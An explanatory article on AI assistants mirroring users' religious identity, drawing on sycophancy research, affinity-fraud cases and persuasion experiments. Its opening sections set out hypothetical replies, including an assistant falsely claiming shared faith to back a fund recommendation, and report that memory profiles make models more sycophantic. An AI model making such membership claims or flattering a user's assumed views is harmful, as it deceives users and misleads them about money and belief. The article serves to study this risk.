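# When language models mirror a user's religious identity to gain trust

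## What it means for an assistant to mirror a user's religion

Mirroring means changing how one speaks, or who one claims to be, to match the listener's identity, which in religious mirroring is a faith. People often mirror each other. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists body language, speech, appearance, values, desires and fears among the things they copy. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text. Because that text includes sermons, prayer books and centuries of scriptural commentary, an assistant can write like a Baptist deacon or an Orthodox rabbi. The worry is that believers often trust fellow believers more readily than strangers, and a language model can produce the signs of a shared faith without effort.

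### One question, five replies

Suppose a user writes that she is Muslim, has £10,000 in savings and wants to know whether to put it into a particular fund. A third of the fund is in government bonds, which pay interest, and the manager charges a high fee of 1.8% a year. Islamic law forbids *riba*, which most scholars take to include such interest. Here are five replies an assistant could write.

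1. It uses a relevant fact about the faith: "About a third of this fund is in government bonds, which pay interest. Many Muslims avoid interest, so you may prefer a fund that Islamic scholars have screened. The 1.8% fee is also high."
2. It adopts the faith's greetings and phrases: "As-salamu alaykum. About a third of this fund is in bonds, so part of your return would be riba. You may prefer a screened fund. The 1.8% fee is also high. May Allah put barakah [blessing] in your savings."
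3. It assumes opinions she never stated: "You won't want anything to do with conventional banks, and you would rather earn less than own shares in a supermarket that sells wine. Leave this fund alone."
4. It claims membership: "We Muslims have to be careful about interest, and a third of this fund is in bonds. The 1.8% fee is also high."
5. It uses that claim to support a recommendation: "I'm a believer too, and I would never point a sister towards anything doubtful. This fund is a good home for your savings."

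A crude way to sort these replies is to delete the religious material and see how the advice changes. Without the sentence about interest, the user loses information she needs, since the fund may be off limits to her. Including it is ordinary useful adaptation, like telling a vegetarian that the soup contains chicken stock. Deleting the greeting, the blessing or "we Muslims" leaves the advice just as good. But deleting the profession of faith from the last reply leaves no reason to buy the fund, because that reply replaced the bonds and the fee with a false statement about the speaker.

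Religious register is the set of greetings, honorifics, quotations and phrases that mark a speaker as belonging to a faith. A membership claim goes further and states that the speaker shares the listener's faith or practises it. "I will pray for you" is a membership claim and also a promise. The difference between register and claim is sometimes small. Adding "sister" to the greeting in the second reply would probably make it a membership claim, but "inshallah" on its own would not, because many Arabic-speaking Christians use the word.

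### Why some of the trust would be unearned

Persuasion researchers usually divide source credibility, or how believable a speaker seems, into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. The warning about bonds might well raise both, and it should, because the user can look up the fund's holdings, see that the warning is right and conclude that the assistant knows something relevant to her. The greeting and the "we" could raise her trust without making the advice any more reliable, and that added trust would be unearned.

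Between people, the greeting carries some information. Someone who uses the phrases of a faith fluently has probably spent years around those who practise it, and someone who has kept the fast every Ramadan has given up a good deal to do so. Such signs of commitment are called costly signals, and others believe them because they are hard or expensive to fake. A language model's fluency is not a costly signal, because the same model can wish one user barakah and quote the Psalms to the next without any sacrifice.

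RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) argues that clergy, texts and communities have always mediated the trust that believers place in forces beyond human understanding. An imam who recommends a fund has teachers who can correct him and a congregation that can hold him responsible if the money disappears. These checks can fail, as when a swindler uses a shared identity to recruit investors from the congregation (affinity fraud). But an assistant that writes "we Muslims" uses the community's standing without being answerable to it. Some believers think the whole problem is that the assistant isn't a member of the community. Rabbi Gilah Langner told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that Jews need other Jews to connect them to their faith's tradition, and doubted that AI could do this.

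The religious register is not wrong in itself. If the user had opened with "as-salamu alaykum", returning the greeting would be good manners, and *riba* is a more exact word for her concern than "interest". Refusing to use either could seem cold or even faintly hostile. But a user who mentioned her religion only because it affects her investments may not want a blessing from her bank's software. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who trained models on individuals' social media posts so that each model resembled the person it was talking to. Many participants called the result creepy, invasive or uncanny. Whether an assistant should adopt a user's religious register is therefore contested, and experiments are needed to determine whether doing so affects trust at all.

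Assuming a user's opinions from her religion is a different problem. Muslims disagree about using conventional banks, and about how much of a company's income may come from forbidden goods before its shares become unacceptable. A reply that assumes the user holds the strictest view may be wrong about her. If it is right, it repeats her own opinion to her while appearing to be independent advice.

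The membership claim is the easiest to judge for accuracy. No current assistant fasts, pays *zakat* (the alms due from a Muslim's wealth) or has savings to keep free of interest. In some cases "we" seems to be only a manner of speaking, as when a nurse asks how we are feeling today, but that does not justify the recommendation in the last reply, which works only if the user takes the claim literally.

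### What "to gain trust" means

An assistant can mirror a user's religion "to gain trust" without intending anything, just as a flower has bright petals to attract bees without having a plan. The phrase can describe the behaviour's effect, if users do trust the assistant more, or the reason the behaviour exists, if training rewarded it. There may still be a person who intends the effect, such as a fund manager who instructs a sales chatbot to present itself as devout.

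Preference training is the kind of training that matters most. A developer has a model write several answers to the same request, and people, or a second model that predicts people's judgments, rate them. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters liked answers that sounded like them, the model would learn to sound like its users, even though no one intended it to. Whether raters do reward a shared faith is a separate empirical question.

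Sycophancy, a better-known product of such training, is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Jain and colleagues treat it as a subset of mirroring and define two forms. Agreement sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's positive self-image, through answers that are too agreeable or flattering. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. It can occur even when the model doesn't explicitly endorse that viewpoint, as when it summarises a news story from the angle a conservative reader would take. Jain and colleagues concede that what counts as "excessive" depends on a value judgment.

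By these definitions, the greeting followed by sound advice is mirroring without sycophancy. The reply about conventional banks is closer to perspective sycophancy, although the user never expressed the perspective. Identity-only sycophancy occurs when a model guesses the user's opinion from an identity label and shifts towards that guess.

### How an assistant learns a user's religion

An identity cue is anything in a conversation that reveals or suggests the user's religion. The most reliable cue is a plain statement, like the one in the savings example. A greeting is weaker evidence, because people use the greetings of other faiths out of courtesy. A name is weaker still, because someone called Maryam may be a Muslim, a Christian or an atheist from a religious family. Cues can also come from the operator, the business that builds a product on top of someone else's model. An operator might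 tell the model, in standing instructions that the user normally does not see, that it is serving members of a Catholic credit union.

Many assistants also store memories of earlier conversations in a short profile and consult it later, so if a user asks for Ramadan recipes in March, her religion could affect an answer about pensions in September. Some products also use data from outside these conversations. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can use a user's web search history, and that Meta's AI app tailors its responses with data from Facebook and Instagram.

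In their own experiment, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without material from these chats. Another model judged whether each answer indicated any wrongdoing by the person asking, and answers that indicated none counted as agreement. With a memory profile, agreement sycophancy increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

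The study tested models from 2025 that have long since been superseded, and it did not look at religion. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, when given synthetic conversations that belonged to no participant, so a long chat history may make some models more agreeable regardless of its content. Still, the result makes it plausible that a line such as "user is Muslim" in a profile would also affect answers to which it is not relevant.

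The same researchers tested perspective sycophancy by having participants rate how closely political explanations reflected their views. The ratings rose, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer the participant's politics accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. The ratings would not have detected a model that guessed wrongly and leaned towards its guess, because the participant would not have recognised the explanation as their own view. Models that know little about a user may therefore still adjust their answers. Wrong guesses matter at least as much as right ones for religion, where the model may have only a label to go on.

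### Mirroring that someone asked for

Assistants often adapt to a user's religion because the user wants them to. An issue of OpenAI's newsletter, *pacing our model development*, describes how Sandhya Simhan taught ChatGPT her own interpretation of Hinduism. She uses the result to apply her values to life decisions and to adapt faith stories for the preschool children she teaches. A pastor who asks for a draft sermon will likewise expect it to contain "we believers", since the pastor is a believer and will be the one saying it to the congregation.

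Religious chatbots go further, since a religious voice is their main feature. Scientific American lists QuranGPT, Gita GPT, Buddhabot and Apostle Paul AI, along with a chatbot that imitates the theologian Martin Luther. Someone who opens the Luther bot has chosen to talk to a character and knows it is an imitation, though they may still trust it too much. An assistant that mirrors a user's religion unasked doesn't tell them it is playing a part, so they may mistake it for a neutral adviser who happens to share their faith.

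It matters who asked for the mirroring, though. If a bank instructs its assistant to speak as a Muslim to customers with Muslim names, the model is doing what it was told, but the customers didn't ask for the mirroring any more than if the model had done it on its own.

A model can also profess a faith without mirroring anyone. *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (The Christian Post, October 2026) described how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had affirmed Jesus as Lord. Days later Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed strong discomfort with efforts to attribute religious or moral authority to AI. Grok's affirmation is close to a membership claim, but it would be mirroring only if Grok changed it to suit the user, affirming the divinity of Jesus to a Christian and denying it to a Muslim. A chatbot that professed the same faith to everybody would not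 be mirroring, though it would still fully raise Altman's worry about authority. An identity-swap test, which sends the same request with only the user's stated religion changed and compares the answers, could distinguish mirroring from a fixed profession of faith.

### How often religion comes up

In October 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how people used ChatGPT for religion from September 2025 to September 2026. ChatGPT receives about 70 million religion-related requests a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), whose reporter reviewed the analysis. About 45% of these requests concern Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

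The remaining 14% or so, some ten million requests a week, fall outside the five largest categories. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths, including modern Paganism and Witchcraft. This also matters for mirroring, because a system that does not recognise a practice as religious is unlikely to adapt to it sensibly.

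Of the weekly requests, 22 million are about studying religious texts and 16 million about practices and holidays. A similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, where an assistant's claim to share the user's religion would probably have the most influence. OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth or a replacement for spiritual guidance". The published figures cover what people ask for but not how ChatGPT words its replies, so they show how often the occasion for mirroring arises but not how often it happens.

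OpenAI's figures also don't show what the users believe. The Norwegian journalist Selbekk (2026) reported them under the headline *Slik bruker kristne ChatGPT* ("How Christians use ChatGPT"), although OpenAI had counted questions about Christianity, whoever asked them. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* included the caution that some of the people asking could be learning about other faiths. Requests about Islam rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rise around Easter, which suggests that many users do observe these feasts. But the count would also include people who aren't Muslim, such as a manager deciding whether to move a team lunch during Ramadan, a pupil with homework on the Five Pillars, and a Catholic about to marry into a Muslim family. If an assistant took their questions as proof of faith and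 answered with "we Muslims", it would be mirroring a religion they don't have.

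## Case reports: how affinity fraud uses shared faith

Swindlers used shared faith to win trust long before chatbots existed, and courts and financial regulators have documented their methods. The *Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, describes affinity fraud as an investment scam that "preys upon members of identifiable groups". Religion is only one of the identities that swindlers exploit. The bulletin's examples include a developer who raised $135 million, mostly from Cuban exiles in South Florida.

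Both the bulletin and the SEC's *Affinity Fraud* page say the fraudsters "frequently are (or pretend to be)" members of the group. Only the pretenders are mirroring in the strict sense, since a lifelong Baptist who swindles other Baptists may talk exactly as he always has. The word "frequently" also leaves room for an outsider who gains access by winning over a member.

### How the scheme works

NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, explains the method with an invented example in its *Informed Investor Advisory*. A man called Jim joins a church, and the pastor introduces him to the congregation. Jim spends several months getting to know people, reads scripture at services and sometimes preaches. One Sunday he offers some parishioners an exclusive investment that he says has no risk, provided they pay before they leave church that day. Desiree,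 who has worshipped there for years, writes a cheque for $2,000. The interest arrives on time, so she hands over the rest of her savings and tells her sister, who invests too. Two months later the payments stop, and Jim stops coming to church soon afterwards.

Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes like this one, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from newer ones. Jim got the first $2,000 because of his standing in the church. He got the rest because he paid interest on time, which would impress someone of any religion. Shared faith probably matters most at the start, before the scheme has a record of payments.

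Winning over a respected member of the group also helps fraudsters. In Religion Unplugged's *Mormons (And People Of Faith In General) More Likely To Be Fraud Victims*, Stacie Bosley, who researches fraud at Hamline University, says they call such a person a "songbird". Some songbirds are accomplices, while others recommend the investment sincerely because the fraudster has made sure they get paid. Rich Brody, who studies fraud at the University of New Mexico, adds that if a Latter-day Saint bishop invests, more of the congregation will follow and ask fewer questions. These bishops are volunteers with ordinary jobs, and they may know no more about finance than other members.

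Brody also says that people often feel no need to research an offer from a trusted member of their church. Many wouldn't know how to. Bosley estimates that fewer than half of Americans could identify a Ponzi scheme if they saw one, so people who don't check an offer aren't always showing misplaced religious trust.

After losing their money, victims often don't tell the authorities. According to the SEC, they try to work things out within the group, particularly when a religious leader persuaded others to join the investment. NASAA adds that some are embarrassed to report the fraud.

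### Greater Ministries International

In 1993 Greater Ministries International, a church in Tampa, Florida, began inviting Christians to give it money and get back double. Judge Fay (2003), ruling on an appeal by one of the church's directors in *United States of America versus Haywood Eudon Hall*, wrote that investors made "gifts" in multiples of $250 and expected the doubled sum within 17 months. The scheme's name became more religious over time, changing from the "Double Your Money Program" to the "Double Your Blessings Program" and then the "Faith Promises Program", while the offer stayed essentially the same.

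The directors said the profits came from mines, offshore commodities and foreign banks, and that some of the profits would feed the homeless and support missionaries. About 1% of the money went to charity. The church never had the assets they described, and its "Bank of Nauru" was a storefront inside its own building in Tampa. Each director took a cash commission of 5% on their recruits' payments, which they called "gas money". Hall received more than $539,000.

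The sales talk was religious. Christianity Today reported that Hall said at one meeting, "The Lord spoke this program into existence by prophecy". Christianity Today's *Fraud* says the promoters cited Luke 6:38, a verse about giving and receiving. The civil-rights group SPLC described an October 1997 videotape in which a speaker told the audience, "It's not our money, it's God's". Such talk gave investors a reason not to ask where the money came from. One participant, Merle Calkins, told Christianity Today that she did not know how the ministry doubled donations and did not want to know.

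The Christian Science Monitor's *Preying on the Prayful* reported that the scheme took $578 million from some 20,000 investors. A Christianity Today report gave lower figures of at least $500 million and 18,000 investors. In August 2001 a federal judge sentenced Gerald Payne, who led the scheme, to 27 years in prison.

Hall's appeal makes it less clear that this was a case of a church exploiting religious trust. The trial judge had lengthened Hall's sentence, reasoning that a pastor who defrauds people abuses a position of trust, but the appeal court reversed that decision. Every victim who testified had come to the meetings to "double their money" rather than for spiritual guidance. Prosecutors had not shown that any victim belonged to Hall's church.

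The ruling settled only a narrow legal question, whether Hall had a personal relationship of trust with the victims. Fay acknowledged that Hall may have used the status of pastor to gain their confidence. A wish to double one's money also doesn't explain why someone would believe a stranger who offers to do it. The talk of prophecy may have made the offer believable, but so may the payments. Christianity Today's *Fraud Trial* reports that many early donors did receive money. The testimony can't show how much the prophecy and the payments each contributed.

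### Ephren Taylor's church tour

Greater Ministries used its own clergy as salesmen, while Ephren Taylor, the chief executive of City Capital, relied more on clergy outside his company. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2012), he toured the United States speaking to congregations and at wealth seminars, and heavily emphasised that his father was a minister. At times people called him "Minister Taylor".

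In October 2009 Taylor visited New Birth Missionary Baptist Church, near Atlanta, where Bishop Eddie Long introduced him. Long promised the congregation, "Everything he says is based on the word of God", according to Ebony's *Ephren Taylor Accused by SEC of $11 Million Ponzi Scheme*. Taylor then offered to show them how to get wealth and use it "for the building of his kingdom".

Taylor offered promissory notes, or IOUs, that paid 12% to 20% a year and supposedly financed laundries, juice bars and petrol stations. He also sold "sweepstakes machines", computers loaded with casino-like games, for up to $4,997 each, and advertised an average return of 300% a year. The machines lost money. The SEC alleged that Taylor and his chief operating officer, Wendy Connor, hid the losses by having their bookkeeper send investors invented returns from newer investors' money, with instructions to pay the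 same "as last month".

The SEC alleged in its complaint that the scheme took in over $11 million. When Taylor was sentenced, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia reported more than 400 victims, who had invested over $16 million (*Ephren Taylor Sentenced To Federal Prison*). Taylor pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and was sentenced to 19 years and seven months in prison.

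Thirteen members of New Birth, who had lost about $1 million in total, sued Long over the introduction. According to Christianity Today's *Megachurch Pastor Eddie Long Sued Over Alleged Ponzi Scheme*, their lawyer said they would not have invested without the bishop's endorsement. The claim is plausible because the congregation had just met Taylor and had little else to judge him by, although the lawyer had an obvious reason to make it and Long settled the case.

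Taylor also sought investors outside churches. He ran online seminars and bought advertising on more than 30 radio stations, which broadcast his one-minute pitch several thousand times. The SEC said the money came primarily from African-American churchgoers, but some of them may have heard about the machines on the radio.

### INDXcoin

A Colorado case raises the possibility that a promoter can sincerely believe his own religious claims. Eli Regalado, the pastor of an online church, and his wife Kaitlyn created a cryptocurrency called INDXcoin in 2022 and sold it mainly to fellow Christians. In the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), Colorado Securities Commissioner Tung Chan quoted the instruction Eli said he had received from God: "Take this to my people for a wealth transfer." Chan alleged that Eli promised investors they would reap up to a hundred times what they "sowed".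 Eli also offered other pastors incentives to invest and sought access to their parishioners. The couple paid at least $374,000 in commissions to people who sold the coin.

The couple also used religious language to answer awkward questions. When investors asked about progress, Chan alleged, the couple told them to have faith in God and expect a financial reward. After lawyers warned that INDXcoin was a security, which the couple would have had to register, Eli wrote that God had said otherwise. An outside auditor gave the coin's software 0 out of 10, but Eli told investors it had been through the industry's toughest audit. When the couple launched their own trading exchange in April 2023, he asked what would happen if he got this wrong and said, "It's not on me, it's on Him", according to Westword's *Denver Pastor and Wife Ordered to Pay $3.4 Million*.

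The exchange ran out of money on its first day. The Regalados had put in $130,000, but buying back every coin would have cost over $300 million, according to Type Investigations' *God Told Them to Sell Crypto. Their Investors Lost Everything* (2026). More than 500 people had bought coins. In September 2025 a Denver judge found that the couple had misled investors and ordered them to pay nearly $3.4 million, the whole amount they had raised. The couple have appealed. The Denver DA's Office also announced 40 criminal counts against them in *Denver Grand Jury Indicts Married Couple in Alleged Multi-Million Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2025). Both cases were still pending in September 2026, and the couple deny wrongdoing.

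Nearly all of the 20 investors who spoke to Type Investigations' reporter had heard of the coin from a friend, relative or faith leader they trusted. Debbie and Jose Bonilla, a retired couple who put in $70,000, heard of it from a minister and his wife. Debbie said that because INDXcoin was a "God-driven vehicle", she hadn't expected the dishonesty found in other cryptocurrencies. Her statement is the most direct evidence in the three cases that an investor relied on shared faith instead of checking the investment. Jose, however, named a different selling point, "that you could become rich overnight".

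The Bonillas also disagree about whether the Regalados are crooks. Jose thinks they acted deliberately, and Debbie thinks they got in over their heads. The Regalados say that shortly before they went into crypto, with no income and bills to pay, they sent their last $2,718.44 to a televangelist's ministry. If so, that was a costly signal. (They later spent some $1.3 million of investors' money on themselves, which is harder to read as devotion.)

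If the couple were sincere, their buyers were right about their faith but wrong to treat it as evidence about a cryptocurrency. Eli had told prospective buyers in a video that he had a criminal record and no experience with crypto. People bought the coin even though he had more or less disclaimed expertise, one of the two components of source credibility.

### What the totals count

In August 2001, state regulators estimated that frauds using religious rhetoric had taken more than $1.8 billion from at least 90,000 investors in three years. The Christian Science Monitor attributed the figures to authorities in 27 states and reported a more than fivefold rise in a decade. Christianity Today (2001) attributed them to NASAA. The figures imply an average loss of about $20,000 per investor. If the total included everything Greater Ministries took, that one church accounted for nearly a third of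 it, so the total is a poor guide to the typical case.

Many cases are much smaller. An SEC list archived in 2009 includes a scheme that took $7.4 million from 125 members of various Christian churches with a pitch "heavily laden with Biblical references". Another scheme on the list raised over $16 million from more than 190 investors, many of them elderly Jehovah's Witnesses. Type Investigations mentions the recent prosecutions of an Instagram influencer who took in over $12 million from Muslim followers and of a couple accused of using faith-based appeals to defraud mainly Haitian immigrants of more than $1 billion. If the accusation is correct, the couple took more than half as much as regulators attributed to all religious frauds between 1998 and 2001.

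Bosley told Religion Unplugged that American counties with more religious adherents also tend to have more fraud cases. This comparison is better evidence than a list of scandals because it includes counties with little fraud. But the victims in more religious counties may not be the religious residents. Fraudsters may also prefer these counties because church directories and prayer lists make people easier to find, rather than because the people are easier to fool. Bosley says the reason for the association isn't clear.

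A more basic limitation of case files is that regulators open them when something has gone wrong, so a loan between two churchgoers that is repaid never appears in them. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 deals between fellow worshippers are fraudulent, against fifty in every 10,000 between strangers. A deal with a stranger would be five times as likely to be fraudulent, but the regulator would still have ten cases of fraud involving shared faith. The three cases show that misplaced trust on a huge scale can accompany shared faith. Measuring how much of that trust the faith caused would require experiments that compare the same pitch with and without it.

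### How far an assistant resembles the fraudster

An assistant that tells a Muslim saver "I'm a believer too" and recommends a fund full of bonds is using religious language much as Hall used prophecy. Both give the listener a religious statement instead of the information they needed about the investment.

An assistant can also reach people of more faiths than any of these promoters did, because it can adopt the language of a different faith with each user. Hall, Taylor and the Regalados all pitched to Christians in the language of a single faith. NASAA's Jim, who had to pretend, needed months of Sundays to get established in one congregation.

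It is less certain that the assumption of good faith carries over to language models. Believers may assume that someone who talks like them means them well, but everyone in these cases was dealing with a human being. A user who remembers that software has no religion may discount its "we". But Eli Regalado told his buyers that he knew nothing about crypto, and they bought anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a notice saying "I am an AI" would be enough.

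Regulators tell investors to research an offer independently, however much they trust the person making it, and many people would now do that by asking an assistant. If the assistant replied to someone like Debbie Bonilla in the promoter's own religious voice, she might take the reply as another religious endorsement and still lack the independent opinion she needed. An assistant could also help her a great deal by pointing out, in any register she liked, that no established exchange listed the coin.

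An assistant's earlier answers can build trust in roughly the way a Ponzi scheme's early payouts do. Someone who has had forty good replies about recipes and tax forms will probably trust the next one. Unlike the scheme's payouts, which are fake from the beginning, those replies really were good, so the trust is at least partly earned. They may not, however, justify trusting the assistant's advice about pensions.

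An AI assistant lacks most of the social ties that affinity fraud relies on. A church could recommend an assistant to its members, but normally no bishop introduces it from the pulpit. The conversation is private, so it doesn't spread from Desiree to her sister, but the same model already reaches millions of people without word of mouth. Privacy also means that other churchgoers don't hear what the assistant told her, and two users who received contradictory professions of faith might never find out. Victims of affinity fraud often keep quiet to protect the group. An assistant's user has no fellow member to protect, but may not realise that there is anything to report.

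The largest difference is that a language model doesn't profit personally, whereas Taylor used investors' money to rent a New York apartment. But a company that told its sales chatbot to sound devout would profit from whatever the chatbot sold.

In that arrangement, the company is the promoter and the assistant is closer to the songbird, the trusted voice that recommends a product without necessarily knowing what is wrong with it. A bishop who unwittingly recommends a fraudulent fund may have invested his own savings in it, which gives him some reason to ask questions first. The assistant has nothing to lose, so it will question the fund only if its training or instructions lead it to.

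## Experiments between people: does shared religion make a speaker more persuasive?

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. They attributed the same submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others. More students adopted an article's opinion when they thought the source was credible, although both groups learned its facts about equally well. A month later this advantage had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the opinion but no longer connected it with the source.

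The usual division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness helps explain why *Pravda* did badly. Its writers might have known a lot about reactors, but an American in 1951 had reason to doubt that they would report it honestly. Shared religion should mainly affect trustworthiness too. A Methodist listener may trust a Methodist physicist more to tell the truth, even though being Methodist doesn't improve the physicist's knowledge of physics. The exception is a question that requires knowledge of the faith, such as whether a fund earns *riba*.

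### How an in-group speaker persuades

An in-group is a group the listener counts themselves part of. In *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*, Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990) gave students at a Californian university a speech with either strong or weak arguments, and attributed it to a student at their own university or at another one. When the speaker was from their own university, the strong speech persuaded them more than the weak one, so they must have paid attention to the arguments. Neither speech persuaded them much when the speaker was from the other university. But when the topic had little to do with their own group, students tended to accept an in-group speaker's position even if the arguments were poor.

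In-group persuasion is therefore not always a failure of judgment. If a Muslim saver reads a warning about bonds more carefully because it uses the word *riba*, she benefits from the religious language. But it can harm her if she takes the rest of the advice on trust. By this account, she would examine arguments about interest closely because interest concerns her faith, but she might accept a 1.8% management fee without question because it doesn't.

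People will also go along with their own group when it is obviously wrong. Abrams and colleagues (1990) had participants compare the lengths of lines after hearing other people give a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which repeats the design with AI models, reports that conformity in the human experiment was 58% when the others belonged to the participant's in-group and 8% when they belonged to an out-group. It gives a baseline of 32% without group labels, the same figure it gives for Solomon Asch's original line experiment of 1951. The baseline may therefore be Asch's figure and not come from a control group in Abrams's study, but the gap between 58% and 8% doesn't depend on it.

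That gap is very large, given that the groups were only students of different subjects. But someone who repeats a wrong answer in front of their peers may not believe it. A private conversation with a single assistant also has no obvious equivalent to the pressure of a unanimous group.

### A Christian scientist recommends a vaccine

*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to a membership claim. The study recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians online in May and June 2021, all of them at least moderately religious. Everyone read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines and read a short essay about doctors' support for the vaccines. For one randomly chosen group, the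 biography also identified Collins as a Christian, the essay gave figures on how many medical experts are people of faith, and Collins began the video by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth".

The religious version raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the belief that he shared the participant's values by 14.2 points. It raised participants' intention to get vaccinated by only 1.45 points (confidence interval 0.16 to 2.73) and their willingness to encourage others by 1.7 points. The effects were larger among more religious participants.

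So the cue affected what people thought of the speaker nearly six times as much as what they planned to do. The subject may partly explain this difference. The participants had already held out through months of public argument about the vaccine, so a few minutes of video had little chance of changing their minds. A saver with no opinion about a particular fund might be easier to persuade. On the other hand, people can state an intention at the end of a survey without acting on it, and Chu and colleagues did not follow participants to find out who got the injection.

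Chu and colleagues think the cue worked by making Collins seem to share the participants' values. In their mediation analysis, which tries to separate the routes by which a cue has its effect, perceived shared values raised trust by an estimated 12.25 points and vaccination intentions by 3.37. Both numbers exceed the total effects. If these estimates are right, something else about the religious version lowered trust by roughly four points and intentions by roughly two. Perhaps some participants disliked hearing a government scientist begin by talking about Jesus. But the estimates may be too high, because the researchers could not randomise who believed that Collins shared their values.

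The experiment also combined a membership claim, some religious language and a set of statistics about doctors, any of which could have produced most of the effect. Collins was a Christian and his advice was good, so participants who trusted him more because of the cue were better off. No participant heard a Christian expert give bad advice. That case matters most for mirroring, though there is no obvious reason the cue would stop working there.

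A shared faith may matter mostly when it corrects an assumption. In *Faith in the Court*, Audette and Weaver varied the religion of a judge in a hypothetical case about the separation of church and state. Calling the judge a committed Christian did not change how legitimate people thought the decision was, but calling the judge an atheist lowered their trust in the court. Americans may assume that a judge is some sort of Christian unless told otherwise. Chu and colleagues expected their participants to assume that a medical expert was secular, and wanted the religious cue to contradict that. If believers assume that software is secular too, an assistant has more to gain than a judge from speaking as one of them.

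### Crosses, headscarves and forbidden food

Cues much smaller than a profession of faith can also affect trust. *Religious signaling and prosociality* (Northover, Quillien and colleagues, 2024) reviews many such experiments. In one series, McCullough and colleagues (2016) asked anthropology students at the University of Connecticut to rate the trustworthiness of men's faces. Some of the men wore a cross on a necklace or had a cross of ashes on their forehead, as some Christians do on Ash Wednesday. The students rated the same faces as more trustworthy with the cross than without it. They also offered the men with a cross more money in a trust game, in which the recipient can return a share or keep it all.

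Non-Christian students responded in the same way, which counts against any theory that the cross worked by signaling a shared faith. *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations* (Hall, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar result. In its first two experiments, Christian undergraduates rated a fictional person as more trustworthy if that person gave a tenth of their income to a religious charity, whether the person was a Christian giving to a Christian charity or a Muslim giving to a Muslim one. The effects were modest, with the donation accounting for roughly 8% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 3% in the second (partial eta squared of 0.08 and 0.03).

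For their third experiment, Hall and colleagues invented a business dinner at a restaurant that served nothing the guest's religion allowed him to eat. Participants trusted the guest more if he went without food than if he ate or if they didn't know whether he had eaten (partial eta squared 0.03). The effect again held for both Catholics and Muslims. Northover and Cohen later ran similar experiments with Muslim, Catholic, and atheist or agnostic students. All three groups trusted a man more if he kept his religion's rules, though the effect was much weaker among the atheists and agnostics (0.03, compared with 0.17 for Muslims and 0.10 for Catholics).

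The rules may not even have to be religious. Ellis and colleagues (2018) showed people the Facebook page of a house painter called Isa, whose boss had taken him out for Korean barbecue. Isa had either refused the meat, because it was Lent or because it wasn't halal, or eaten a "ton" of it anyway. People trusted him slightly more when he abstained, and the same was true when he was described as an ordinary vegetarian. In another experiment, Americans who were not Hindus preferred, by a fairly wide margin (0.70 standard deviations), a Hindu vegetarian who stuck to his diet, whether his reasons were religious or secular.

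Part of what these experiments measure must be dislike of hypocrites. A man who gives up meat for Lent and then boasts about his barbecue has shown that he breaks his promises, and people would hold that against him whatever they thought of Lent. In Hall and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants read about a man who found a wallet. If he kept the money, they strongly tended to guess that he was a Catholic who ignored the rules of his religion rather than one who followed them (a correlation of 0.73). If he returned it, they leaned only slightly towards the Catholic who followed the rules (0.12). For Muslims, the two correlations were closer, at 0.47 and 0.29.

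If visible devotion impresses outsiders, a chatbot with a fixed religious voice could win some trust from people of other faiths without mirroring their religion. But the people in these stories had given up money or gone hungry at a business dinner. A chatbot can't make such sacrifices, so the finding may not apply to it.

### Nulls and backlash

Other experiments found that religious cues had no effect, or worked only under narrow conditions. In Mauritius, Shaver, Lang and colleagues (2018) asked Christians and Hindus to divide money among ten men in photographs, some of whom wore a religious badge, either a cross or white Hindu prayer ashes. When a man shared the participant's ancestry, wearing the badge of the participant's religion made his odds of receiving money nearly four times as high as wearing no badge. His trustworthiness rating also rose, but not significantly. If he wore the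 other religion's badge, his rating fell, but he didn't receive less money. Badges made hardly any difference for men of the other ancestry.

This contradicts the Connecticut result, in which outsiders also trusted people wearing the cross. It also suggests that a religious badge may fail when the listener sees other signs that the speaker is an outsider. An assistant that writes "we Muslims" has a similar difficulty because the listener knows it is software, although a man of the wrong ancestry could at least be a sincere convert.

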